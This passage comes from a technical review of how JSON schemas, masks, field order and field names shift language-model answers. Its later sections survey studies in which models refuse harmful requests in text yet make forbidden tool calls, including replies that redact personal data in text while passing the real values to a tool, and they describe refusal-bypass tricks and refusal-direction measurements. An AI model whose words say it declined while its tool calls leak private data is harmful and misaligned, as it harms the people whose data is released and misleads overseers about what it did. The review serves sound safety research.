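The earlier agent that chose between `send_draft` and `ask_user` reaches this limit. Without a mask, its output fell outside the schema 57% of the time, and the mask changed the outcome in all of those cases and no others.

Accuracy can't rise or fall by more than this either. If enforcement alone caused Llama-3.1-8B's loss of 25.3 points, at least about a quarter of its answers to the unenforced JSON prompt must have contained something the mask would have blocked, perhaps working written before the opening brace. Verma found that a schema changed nothing when the same model's function calls were already valid.

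"Valid" here has to mean exactly what the mask permits. A lenient parser may accept outputs that the mask would have prevented, such as those with unusual spacing or a different order of fields.

### Valid answers that are wrong

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models small enough to run on a phone or laptop (0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters) on short arithmetic, logic and text tasks. Ray first asked for JSON in the prompt and then enforced a schema with a single answer field.

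| Outcome | JSON requested (%) | Schema enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, in any form | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Correct answer that software could use | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Valid output with a wrong answer | 49.5 | 88.9 |
| Valid output in total | 61.5 | 100.0 |

The mask barely changed the share of usable correct answers, because without it the models had put many correct answers into broken JSON. The failures changed more. More than a third of outputs were invalid without the mask, and a program could have rejected those and tried again. Once the mask was applied, nearly all the failures were wrong answers that a program would accept.

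In a second test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to schedule 200 meetings by filling in a calendar tool's arguments. It produced valid objects every time, whether or not Ray enforced the schema, but the share of correct ones fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. Almost all the new errors were wrong durations. In one case the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model wrote 180.

Masking alone can't explain a drop of 43.5 points if the model's unmasked outputs were all valid. Either the mask was stricter than Ray's validity check, or something else differed between the conditions, possibly the prompt. Ray's printed template does not name fields such as `duration_minutes`, yet the model got all of them right 200 times without a mask, so it had probably seen them somewhere. The test shows that a schema check can miss a serious fault in an agent's calls, but it is weak evidence that the mask caused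 the fault.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested models on extracting facts from 115 meeting transcripts, a task that needs little reasoning. Every condition used the same prompt, which contained the schema, and in one condition the provider also enforced the schema. With enforcement, the share of correct values rose from 23.7% to 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 19.0% to 21.2% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell from 18.0% to 17.3% for GPT-5.4.

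Most of these changes come from the scoring, which gave no credit for any value in an output that broke the schema. Dividing each score by the share of valid outputs gives the approximate accuracy of the valid ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this was 27.6% without enforcement and 28.2% with it. The other two models' accuracy also changed by less than a point. Enforcement made the Gemini models' outputs valid more often, but had almost no effect on the accuracy of valid outputs.

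Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, used causal inference to separate the effect of an output format from the effect of the accompanying instructions. Ordinary scores for GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks appeared to show a mix of gains, losses and no change. The causal analysis found no effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios, and in three of the other five the particular instructions also contributed. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) takes this as a sign that other factors may have confounded the effects in earlier studies. The finding is consistent with the small losses that Lee and colleagues found in newer commercial models, but it is little evidence about the open-weight models that lost accuracy in nearly every test.

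### When a format improves accuracy

A format most clearly helps models that often fail without one. In Ray's main test, SmolLM2-1.7B gained accuracy from the schema because it wrote JSON so badly without one. Similarly, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, while instruction-tuned models frequently did worse on generation tasks.

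Diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right, can gain even more from enforcement. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports that one such model, Dream-7B, made correct function calls in JSON 63.9% of the time with greedy decoding but only 22.3% of the time with sampling at a temperature of 1. Enforcing the format during sampling brought accuracy back to nearly the greedy level.

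A format can also improve how a model works through a problem. When answering in free form, OLMo 3.1 32B guessed on 16% of the logic puzzles without reasoning, which a required reasoning field prevented. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano also did better on these puzzles with a format. Lee and colleagues confirmed by hand that most of the free-form failures were real reasoning errors. These gains came from the layout of the answer and did not require a mask.

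### Choices with no correct answer

Apart from the writing test, all these experiments measured accuracy, which shows whether a format helps or hinders a model in reaching a known answer. Many of an agent's choices have no known answer, and a small effect on accuracy does not imply a small effect on those choices.

A format can change individual answers without changing accuracy, as when it makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. But if it makes an agent send ten drafts it would have held back and hold back ten it would have sent, it has changed twenty of the agent's decisions.

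Another is that a strong preference for the correct answer hides shifts in probability. If a format halves the odds of an option that had a probability of 99%, the probability falls only to 98%. If the model was evenly divided, it falls from 50% to 33%. Conversely, a format that cuts a calculation short may greatly reduce accuracy in mathematics without affecting a choice that needs no calculation.

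Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, measured such choices directly, with 30 prompts such as "Name a tree" and one that said only "Pick a word". The models replied with one word in the plain condition and put the word in a JSON object in the other. Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, −log₂ of the share of the other models' answers that matched it, with a small correction for answers that no other model gave.

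Asking for JSON lowered the average surprisal from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, so the models' answers became more alike. When asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time in plain text and 64% of the time in JSON. For the 36 models whose providers could enforce a schema, the average was 1.79 bits in plain text, 1.56 when asked for JSON and 1.53 with enforcement. Almost all of the drop came from asking, as we would expect, because models that nearly always follow the format when asked leave enforcement very little to block.

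XML had about the same effect as JSON, but YAML and CSV had no reliable effect, and asking for the answer in square brackets made the answers slightly more varied. Parikh thinks training on tool calls is the main cause. But the experiment used only one wording for each format, and naming a tree has no consequences. The size of the effect may therefore differ when an agent decides whether to delete a file.

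Parikh also ran a repeated comparison, which the flip rates lack. It covered 144 cases in which a model had consistently given an unusual answer in plain text. Parikh sampled each case 20 times in each condition, and the answers shifted significantly in 76 cases. About a tenth of such findings would be false alarms. Asked to name a fruit in plain text, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 both answered "mango" all 20 times. In JSON, Fable still chose mango 19 times, while Terra chose "apple" every time.

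## How field order, names and room to reason affect the answer

Asking for JSON also fixes the order of the fields, their names and how much the model can write before it answers. Each of these can change the answer even when the mask blocks no tokens.

### The decision before the reasons

Suppose the agent that handles expense claims has to give a reason for each decision. Its schema could list the two fields in either order:

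```json
"properties": {
  "decision": { "type": "string", "enum": ["approve", "reject"] },
  "reason":   { "type": "string" }
}
```

```json
"properties": {
  "reason":   { "type": "string" },
  "decision": { "type": "string", "enum": ["approve", "reject"] }
}
```

Both versions hold the same information, but the model writes from left to right, so it works out different probabilities for them:

```
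decision first:  P(decision | claim) × P(reason | claim, decision)
reason first:    P(reason | claim)   × P(decision | claim, reason)
```

If the decision field comes first, the model chooses from the claim alone and then writes a reason for a choice it can no longer change, whereas if the reason comes first, every word of it can influence the choice. The order wouldn't matter if the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, because each combination of decision and reason would be equally likely either way. But nothing in how a model generates text makes its probabilities consistent.

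Castillo's *Structured outputs: don't put the cart before the horse* (2024) compared GPT-4o's accuracy on LiveBench reasoning questions when the reasoning field came before the answer field and when it came after. The prompt contained the schema, JSON mode was on, and the code rejected any reply with its fields in the wrong order. Over three runs, GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first.

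The same swap made little difference when the task was to name the style of a painting. The blog post *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* tested four models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. Their scores changed by less than two points, and two of the models did slightly better with the answer first. On a harder version that added a letter-counting step, GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 3.9% to 10.2% with the reasoning first, but the other three scores again changed by less than two points. Recognizing a style probably doesn't need written steps, and all the scores on the harder version were too low to allow much comparison.

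Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, tested whether the cause is the left-to-right order itself. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B lost 67% of its accuracy, falling to about 23%, when the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning. LLaDA, a diffusion model, lost 4%. LLaDA keeps the tokens with the highest confidence, wherever they are in the text, and revises the rest. On one set of arithmetic problems, it settled on the answer at step 63 of 256 on average, even though the answer came first in the text. When the researchers made it work from left to right, it settled on the answer at step 12.

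Newer models can also gain from writing a reason first. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, had models sort 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument. The labels were invented words such as `tomil` and `varek`, so the models had to rely on definitions in the schema. With hidden reasoning turned off, adding a required reasoning field before the label raised GPT-5.4's score from 80.0% to 100%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 82.9% to 97.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 53.8% to 77.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 already scored 100% without the field. Because the experiment compared including the field with omitting it, it shows the value of room to reason but doesn't isolate the effect of field order.

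Even if a developer lists the reason first in the schema, the output may put it after the decision. Under Anthropic's ordering rule, an optional `reason` moves behind a required `decision`. The alphabetical sorting that Castillo found in Gemini would also put `decision` first, but according to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025), models from Gemini 2.5 onward keep the schema's order.

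Less obviously, a field's name can commit the model to an answer before it writes its reason, as in Google's own example of this feature. The example sorts messages into spam, with a `reason` and a `spam_type`, and non-spam, with a `summary` and an `is_safe` flag. The reason comes before the type of spam, but only the spam branch has a `reason` field, so the model has already classified the message as spam once it writes that field's name.

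### Hard mathematics in four formats

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Hengxin Fan gave GPT-4o-mini 100 hard competition problems in several formats:

| Format | Correct answers (%) | Median length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Free form, thinking step by step | 60 | 752 |
| JSON mode | 51 | 436 |
| Long schema in the prompt | 34 | 852 |
| Forced tool call | 10 | 328 |

The nine-point gap between free form and JSON mode could be due to chance, but the other two losses are too large for that. The long schema was 1,774 characters long and had fields for a description of the problem, the known values, an approach, checked steps and a final answer. When forced to call the tool, the model wrote only the tool's arguments, with no working before them. When it could choose whether to call the tool, it called it for only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%.

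Fan attributes the losses to competition for capacity. A model writing JSON has to keep track of brackets, quotation marks and field order while solving the problem, and a model near the limit of its ability can't do both well. To test this, Fan varied the length of the schema:

| Format requested | GPT-4o-mini (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free form | 59.0 | 56.3 | 86.0 |
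| Answer only | 53.7 | 17.0 | 89.7 |
| One reasoning field | 58.3 | 58.7 | 90.3 |
| Structured steps | 47.1 | 54.3 | 86.0 |
| Long schema | 36.3 | 42.3 | 55.3 |

The row with one reasoning field doesn't fit an explanation based on JSON syntax, because that format also needs brackets and quotation marks but barely lowered the models' performance. GPT-4o's performance collapsed with the answer-only schema because, as Fan recognizes, the format left no place for reasoning.

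The long schema's effect is harder to explain. Fan also asked for the schema's contents in ordinary prose. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% in free form, 53.7% in the detailed prose and 34.3% in JSON, so the extra contents account for less than a third of its loss. Haiku fell from 80.7% in the detailed prose to 52.5% in JSON, but about half of its JSON replies hit the 2,048-token limit, and it scored 84.0% when the limit was 8,192. Most of Haiku's loss therefore came from hitting the limit. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and a higher one barely improved its score.

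Fan then told the models to reason freely before writing the JSON in the same reply. This recovered 80% of the accuracy Haiku had lost and 87% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost, raising GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 37.4% to 56.7%. Fan takes this as support for the capacity account. But the new prompt had only 522 characters, so it can't have contained the long schema. A short schema with one reasoning field did just as well without delaying the JSON, so part of the recovery may have come from dropping the long schema.

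GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and its scores are a poor guide to current models. In the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% both in free form and with the long schema. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, but the difference is seven problems out of 133 and could be chance. All such figures may not hold up when a test is repeated. In a separate batch, Sonnet scored 93% with the long schema, but when Fan repeated that condition later, it scored 60% and 63%. Fan suspects a change in the provider's software, because Sonnet's scores in the other formats held steady.

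### Field names and descriptions

The decoder writes a field's name into the text before the model chooses the value, so the name can act as an instruction. Le (2026) tested this in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* by changing one field's name from the neutral `steps` to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

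The name appeared both in the prompt's description of the schema and in the schema that the decoder enforced, and Le changed the two separately. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, using greedy decoding:

| Model | `steps` in both places | Renamed in the decoder only | Renamed in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1 | 79.4 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
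| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 69.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.6 | 89.8 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 15.4 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5 | 48.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 76.4 | 82.8 |

Changing only the enforced name moved accuracy by between −12 and +8 points. However, the prompt still called the field `steps` while the decoder wrote a different name, which may have confused some models. Llama-3.2-3B lost 12 points when the names differed and gained 8 when the prompt and decoder both used the new name. A developer who renames a field would usually change both, and doing so raised accuracy for six of the seven models.

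The evidence is weaker on MATH-500, where most of the changes could be due to chance. Some effects depend on the decoder's settings. On GSM8K, renaming the enforced field raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 6 points under greedy decoding but lowered it by 13 points when Le sampled at a temperature of 0.8.

Field descriptions can override the prompt, even in recent models. In another part of the test with invented labels, Lin put the correct definitions in the system prompt and swapped them in the schema's description. Accuracy fell from 100% to 73.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 83.8% to 65.8% for Sonnet 4.6. Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four labels, so it was mostly following the wrong definitions. GPT-5.4 was unaffected. Such a complete contradiction is unlikely in practice, but a description left unchanged after a policy change could have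 a similar, milder effect.

Lin's test did not involve tool calls, but models receive tool names and descriptions in much the same way. The PA-Tool experiments showed that renaming tools can by itself change how often a model calls no tool. OpenAI advises developers to choose clear names and descriptions and to test which structure works best.

### The order of the permitted values

Reordering the values in an `enum` doesn't change which tokens the mask permits, so the order can affect the choice only if the list is also in the model's prompt. It often is, because developers put schemas there and providers insert tool definitions.

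The order of the options can matter a great deal when the model has no strong preference. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had models choose between pairs of texts, such as two descriptions of a product. GPT-4 chose whichever product came first about 75% of the time. Presenting each pair in both orders balances this bias but can hide a real preference. Suppose a model picks the first item regardless of content in 80% of cases, and picks the AI-written text nine times out of ten in the rest. Overall, it picks the AI-written text only 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9).

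Order matters much less when one answer is clearly right. *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the options for the model gemma4-31b on three easy classification tasks. The answer changed for 0.9% of 106 sentiment questions, 2.4% of 82 hardware questions and none of 58 tickets in JSON. The model's accuracy was above 96% on all three tasks, so these results don't show how order affects close decisions.

The labels on options can also bias answers. *GYROval* (2026), which reviews this research, cites evidence that a label such as "A" attracts more answers than the position does, and that a preference for "A" across 43 models persisted when the options were shuffled. Researchers still disagree about the direction of the position effect, and *Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that biases toward positions and letters varied between models. To test an agent for these biases, a developer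 should therefore shuffle both the order of the options and the label each one gets.

### Reasoning before the format begins

The simplest way to keep a strict format and still let the model reason first is to use a model that reasons before replying. Anthropic applies the grammar only to Claude's direct output, so Claude can think without constraint and then write the JSON. With thinking on, Opus 4.7's accuracy in JSON on the AIME problems rose from 91.0% to 94.7%. In Lin's test, hidden reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 80% to 100% but did not help Sonnet 4.6, which scored 81.7% with it. Adding the visible reasoning field raised Sonnet's score to 99.2%. Perhaps Sonnet did little hidden reasoning about such short messages.

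Anthropic warns that Claude may refuse if a field asks for its thinking or step-by-step reasoning, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

The other remedies split the work into two steps. Reddy and colleagues call their version draft-conditioned constrained decoding. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a draft with no format constraint.
2. The software adds the draft to the context.
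3. The same model, or a smaller one, writes the final answer under the usual mask.

The mask permits the same tokens as before, but the model gives them more probability (a higher feasible mass) because its draft already contains the answer. On GSM8K, the draft raised accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters, from 49.4% to 73.9% for one with 1.5 billion, and from 86.4% to 95.2% for one with 14 billion. The smallest gain was about two percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B.

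Much of this gain may come from giving the model room to reason. In their example, the only field is the answer. A model asked for this format can still write out its reasoning before the JSON, but a mask prevents that. On MATH-500, asking the 14-billion-parameter model for the format lowered its accuracy from 76.0% to 70.8%, and adding the mask lowered it to 47.6%. Masking caused much smaller losses in *The Format Tax*, where every format had a place for reasoning.

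A more general approach is two-pass formatting, where a second request, which may use a different prompt or model, converts a finished answer into the required format. *The Format Tax* found that separating reasoning from formatting recovered most of the lost accuracy. Fan tested a two-round version in which the model first solved the problem, then submitted its answer through a tool. GPT-4o-mini scored 59%, compared with 60% in free form and 10% with a forced tool call in a single round.

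### Whether the second pass can change the decision

A second pass generates new text, so it may not keep the draft's decision. On MATH-500, the draft method raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 47.6% to 58.6%, but the model scored 76.0% in free form. With this method, all six models scored 4 to 19 points below their free-form accuracy. If the drafts were as good as the free-form answers, the second pass must have lost many correct answers. Some of these may have been correct but written in a notation that the scoring didn't accept. Reddy and colleagues scored only the final outputs, so we can't tell how often the draft and the final answer disagreed.

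If the schema has no option for the draft's decision, the second pass must change that decision. Suppose the expense agent's draft decides to ask for a clearer receipt, but the schema permits only `approve` and `reject`. The model might then give `reject` a probability of 0.04 and `approve` 0.01, with the rest on words that the mask blocks. The agent would reject the claim 80% of the time, whereas without a draft it approved the claim 75% of the time. The draft has changed the usual outcome from approval to rejection, although it recommended neither.

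Choosing among several drafts can make this worse. Reddy and colleagues' algorithm can write several drafts and keep the one whose final answer had the highest total log feasible mass. A draft that recommends asking for a receipt would score badly because the schema can't express that conclusion, so the algorithm would tend to discard it in favor of a draft that recommends approving or rejecting.

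Even a schema with every option leaves room for copying errors. The chance that the agent finally takes action a is

```
P(final = a) = Σ_d P(draft recommends d) × P(final = a | draft recommends d)
```

If the second pass always copies the draft's recommendation, the agent chooses each action as often as its drafts recommend it. Small copying error rates matter most for rare actions. Suppose 3% of an agent's drafts recommend sending an email and 97% recommend holding it, and the second pass copies correctly 95% of the time. The agent then sends the email in 7.7% of cases (0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.05), more than twice as often as its drafts recommend.

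A developer can measure these errors by saving the drafts, having a person label what each one recommends, and running the second pass several times on each draft. Adding a permitted value such as `draft_does_not_fit` also helps, because it lets the second pass report when a draft's recommendation matches none of the other values.

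## Why refusals in text often do not carry over to tool calls

The action a second pass produces may not match the draft it was given. A similar mismatch can happen without a second pass, when a model refuses a harmful request in text but also makes the tool call that carries it out. Several groups measured this in 2026, mostly in settings where the model could answer in text, so the format did not prevent a refusal.

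### Runs with both a refusal and a forbidden call

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, as assistants in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. Each assistant had four or five simulated tools backed by data containing planted personal details. Each field had seven requests for restricted data, most of which used known tricks for getting around refusals, and two legitimate requests as controls. The study also varied the system prompt, the wording, and whether software blocked forbidden calls. This gave 17,420 usable runs.

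They scored text and tool calls separately. A run counted as safe in text if the model's final message contained a refusal and none of the planted details. It counted as safe in tool calls if the model attempted no forbidden call, even one the software would have blocked. The runs of interest were safe in text but not in tool calls.

One system prompt told the models to check that a request was authorized before calling any tool, and to explain why they couldn't comply if it seemed to break privacy rules. Even with this prompt, 219 runs, about 5% of the total, contained both a refusal and a forbidden call. In 167 of them the model made one forbidden call, and in the other 52 it made two. Nearly half of the 219 runs (108) came from the legal requests.

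The rate looks higher when measured only among runs with a text refusal. With the same prompt, between 1.0% (Claude) and 31.3% (DeepSeek) of those runs also contained a forbidden call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, the figure was 7.2% for Claude and 79.3% for GPT-5.2.

However, many of these runs may not show a model refusing and acting anyway. The refusal comes from the final message, after all the calls, so a model could look up a record, see that it was private, and then decline to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this but argue that the call itself is the violation, since a real system would already have released the data. In four of the six fields, the scoring counted any call to a tool that reads data as forbidden, whatever the model asked for, while in the other two it also took the arguments into account.

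Blocked calls may have inflated the count too. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and told the model so. If the model then reported that it couldn't provide the records, that report could have been counted as a refusal. The published rates imply about 1,000 mismatched runs across all three system prompts, but only 511 of those were runs without blocking. The third of runs with blocking therefore produced about half of the mismatches.

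A good score for tool-call safety can mean only that a model rarely uses tools. With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while no other model exceeded 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, the six models each avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

### Requests that a model refuses in chat

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, avoided the timing problem by comparing separate conversations. They wrote requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions, for a chat without tools, a model with tools, and a model with tools under added pressure to comply. Twenty fixed rules identified unsafe calls from their arguments, such as a call that asked for protected health information or filled in a required approval field with `skip_approval`. These rules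 flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests.

The researchers then took the harmful requests that each model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe call in the ordinary version with tools:

| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Unsafe call after a chat refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 13.2 |
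| Command R7B | 66.7 | 9.8 |

Refusals in chat did not reliably predict behavior with tools. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen3-14B was more than twice as likely to follow a refusal with an unsafe call. Command R7B's rate was again low because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, though all of those calls were unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered the rate for all five models, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

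The wording also changed between versions. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the others asked the model to use particular ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore say they can't attribute the unsafe calls to the availability of tools alone.

The transcripts include two replies in which Gemma refused in text but also produced a tool call. In the first, it refused to pull a patient's record without an access request and asked for the patient's ID, but it also made a call for the full record of patient `12345`. In the second, it declined to open a privileged legal file, offered to demonstrate how it would use the tool, and wrote that it had only simulated the call, but the software recorded a real one. If software finds calls by matching patterns in the text, it can't distinguish a demonstration from an instruction, so the format may have turned Gemma's demonstration into an action.

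### What the refusal direction explains

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in space. Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that a single direction in this space strongly influences whether a chat model refuses. To estimate this refusal direction, Gupta and colleagues recorded the activations just before each chat reply and compared the averages for harmful and harmless requests:

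```
r = (harmful average − harmless average), scaled to length 1
refusal activation = x · r
```

Here x is the list of activations for a new prompt. The dot product x · r measures how far x lies along the refusal direction r.

Tools weakened this signal in four of the five models, all except Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. So if we pick one run with an unsafe call and one without at random, the unsafe run has the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

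To test whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers ran the prompts with tools but set the refusal activation to its value for the matching chat prompt. This stopped 13% of unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command R7B and 90% in Gemma. Gemma's figure is based on few cases, because it had made unsafe calls on only 13% of the prompts. In every model, most of the improvement came from the model making no call rather than a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

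The signal therefore has more influence on whether a model acts than on how safely it acts. Restoring it may have fixed so few cases because refusal also depends on other directions, layers or positions in the text. The chosen direction may also be a poor measure of refusal in some models. Removing it from Qwen should have reduced refusals in chat, but they rose from 78% to 94%.

### Whether refusal training carries over

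Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that text and tool calls come from partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the text. As evidence, they describe replies in which GPT-5.2 replaced personal details with "[REDACTED]" in its text but put the real values in a tool call's arguments.

If refusing in text and choosing tool calls were completely separate processes, training a model to refuse in text would not affect its calls. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this in *Before Retrieval Begins* with seven open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model had one tool, which fetched a web page, and could choose whether to call it. The prompt gave the address of a page and asked the model either to use the page for one of 296 harmful tasks or to summarize it.

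The models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the summaries but only 8% to 90% of the harmful tasks, so the harmfulness of a request affected their calls. Of the harmful calls, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn. The model had not yet seen the page, so these refusals can't have been reactions to what the tool returned. Some of the refusals in *Mind the GAP* could have been.

Nawal and colleagues then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The training examples contained no tools. The results were:

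| Model | Harmful tasks with a call, before → after (%) | Summaries with a call, after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9 → 28.4 | 95.9 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5 → 29.7 | 94.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3 → 50.7 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2 → 28.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 → 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3 → 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 → 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the first three models, refusal training clearly carried over to tool calls. Their rate of harmful calls fell by 19.6 to 61.5 points, but they still fetched pages for nearly all the summaries. The other results are harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B also became less willing to help with summaries, Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool altogether, and Qwen began repeating the tokens that mark a tool call. The researchers trained each model only once, with the same settings, so different settings might have avoided these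 failures.

The results suggest that refusal in text and refusal in tool calls aren't completely separate, but they don't show that refusal training is enough. The most improved models still fetched the page for more than a quarter of harmful tasks. Models could also do harm without the tool: before training, Mistral-7B rarely used it, but nearly two thirds of its replies without a call were harmful answers from memory.

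### Which change lowers refusals

Moving from chat to tools usually changes several things at once. The model receives a list of tools, the system prompt describes it as an agent, the request may mention tools, and the scoring is based on tool calls instead of text. The model may also have learned different habits from its training on tool calls.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, kept the prompts identical and changed only whether the model had tools. The task was to transfer money with a limit of $1,000 per transaction and a ban on splitting larger sums. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules, but with tools it broke them in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on how the request was framed. The comparison mixes two kinds of violation, because a model without tools can only give bad advice,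 not make a bad transfer.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, came closest to separating the causes. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in five conditions:

- **Chat:** an ordinary system prompt and no tools.
- **Agent prompt:** a system prompt that described the model as an agent and told it to call tools, but no tools.
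- **Tools listed:** an agent prompt without the instruction to call tools, a list of tools, and a request to answer in prose.
- **Tools encouraged:** the same, but with the instruction to call tools put back into the system prompt.
- **Call requested:** the tools, the full agent prompt, and a request to carry out the task by calling them.

These are the percentages of harmful requests that the models refused:

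| Model | Chat | Agent prompt | Tools listed | Tools encouraged | Call requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
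| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

Describing the model as an agent made little consistent difference to refusals. Listing the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even though the prompt asked for prose. This accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, and instructions to call the tools accounted for the rest.

Some of the drop in refusals could come from a change in scoring. In the first two conditions, which had no tools, another model judged whether the text was a refusal. In the other three, software looked for calls to the relevant tools. A chat model may also say "I can't" because it has no tools, but this was the only stated reason in at most 5.2% of chat replies to harmful requests. The Llama models mostly gave no reason, so their chat refusals are harder to interpret.

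When tools were present, Rodríguez and colleagues could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests fairly well using the models' activations. But at the same measured level of harmfulness, the models were less likely to refuse than without tools, so the information about harm had less effect on the decision.

The format of the tool list may be part of the cause. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat but only 3% as an agent. The researchers then rewrote the tools' JSON descriptions as plain text, keeping their names, functions and arguments. They used a refusal direction taken from chat to measure how well the model's activations separated harmful from harmless requests. The AUC was 0.927 in chat, 0.740 with the JSON descriptions and 0.885 with the plain-text ones. When they kept the JSON but replaced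 the meaningful words with invented ones, the AUC rose only to 0.776, so the layout seemed to matter more than what the tools did.

Pan and colleagues also asked four models to judge whether a request was safe before letting them act on it. On average, the models refused 70.6% of harmful requests when the check used plain descriptions, and 45.0% when it used JSON. But GPT-5.4-mini refused less often with plain descriptions (57.4% against 66.4%). They suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate JSON descriptions with taking action. They didn't test this, and their experiments changed the format of the model's input rather than the rules for its output.

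### An experiment that changes only the mask

None of these researchers turned a mask on and off while keeping everything else the same, so none measured the enforcement effect on refusals. Janghoon Lee did this when comparing tool choices for harmless requests, and the same design would work for harmful ones.

The experiment would give an open-weight model a harmful request and a list of tools, including one called `decline_request`. It would then run exactly the same prompt with three decoders:

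1. No mask.
2. A mask that permits either ordinary text or a valid tool call.
3. A mask that permits only a valid tool call.

Suppose that without a mask, the model refuses in text 70% of the time, calls `decline_request` 5% of the time, makes a valid forbidden call 20% of the time, and tries to make a forbidden call but gets the syntax wrong 5% of the time. If all calls begin with the same token and the mask corrects the faulty ones, the results would be:

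| Outcome | No mask (%) | Text or valid call (%) | Valid call only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in text | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| `decline_request` | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Valid forbidden call | 20 | 25 | 83 |
| Faulty forbidden call | 5 | 0 | 0 |

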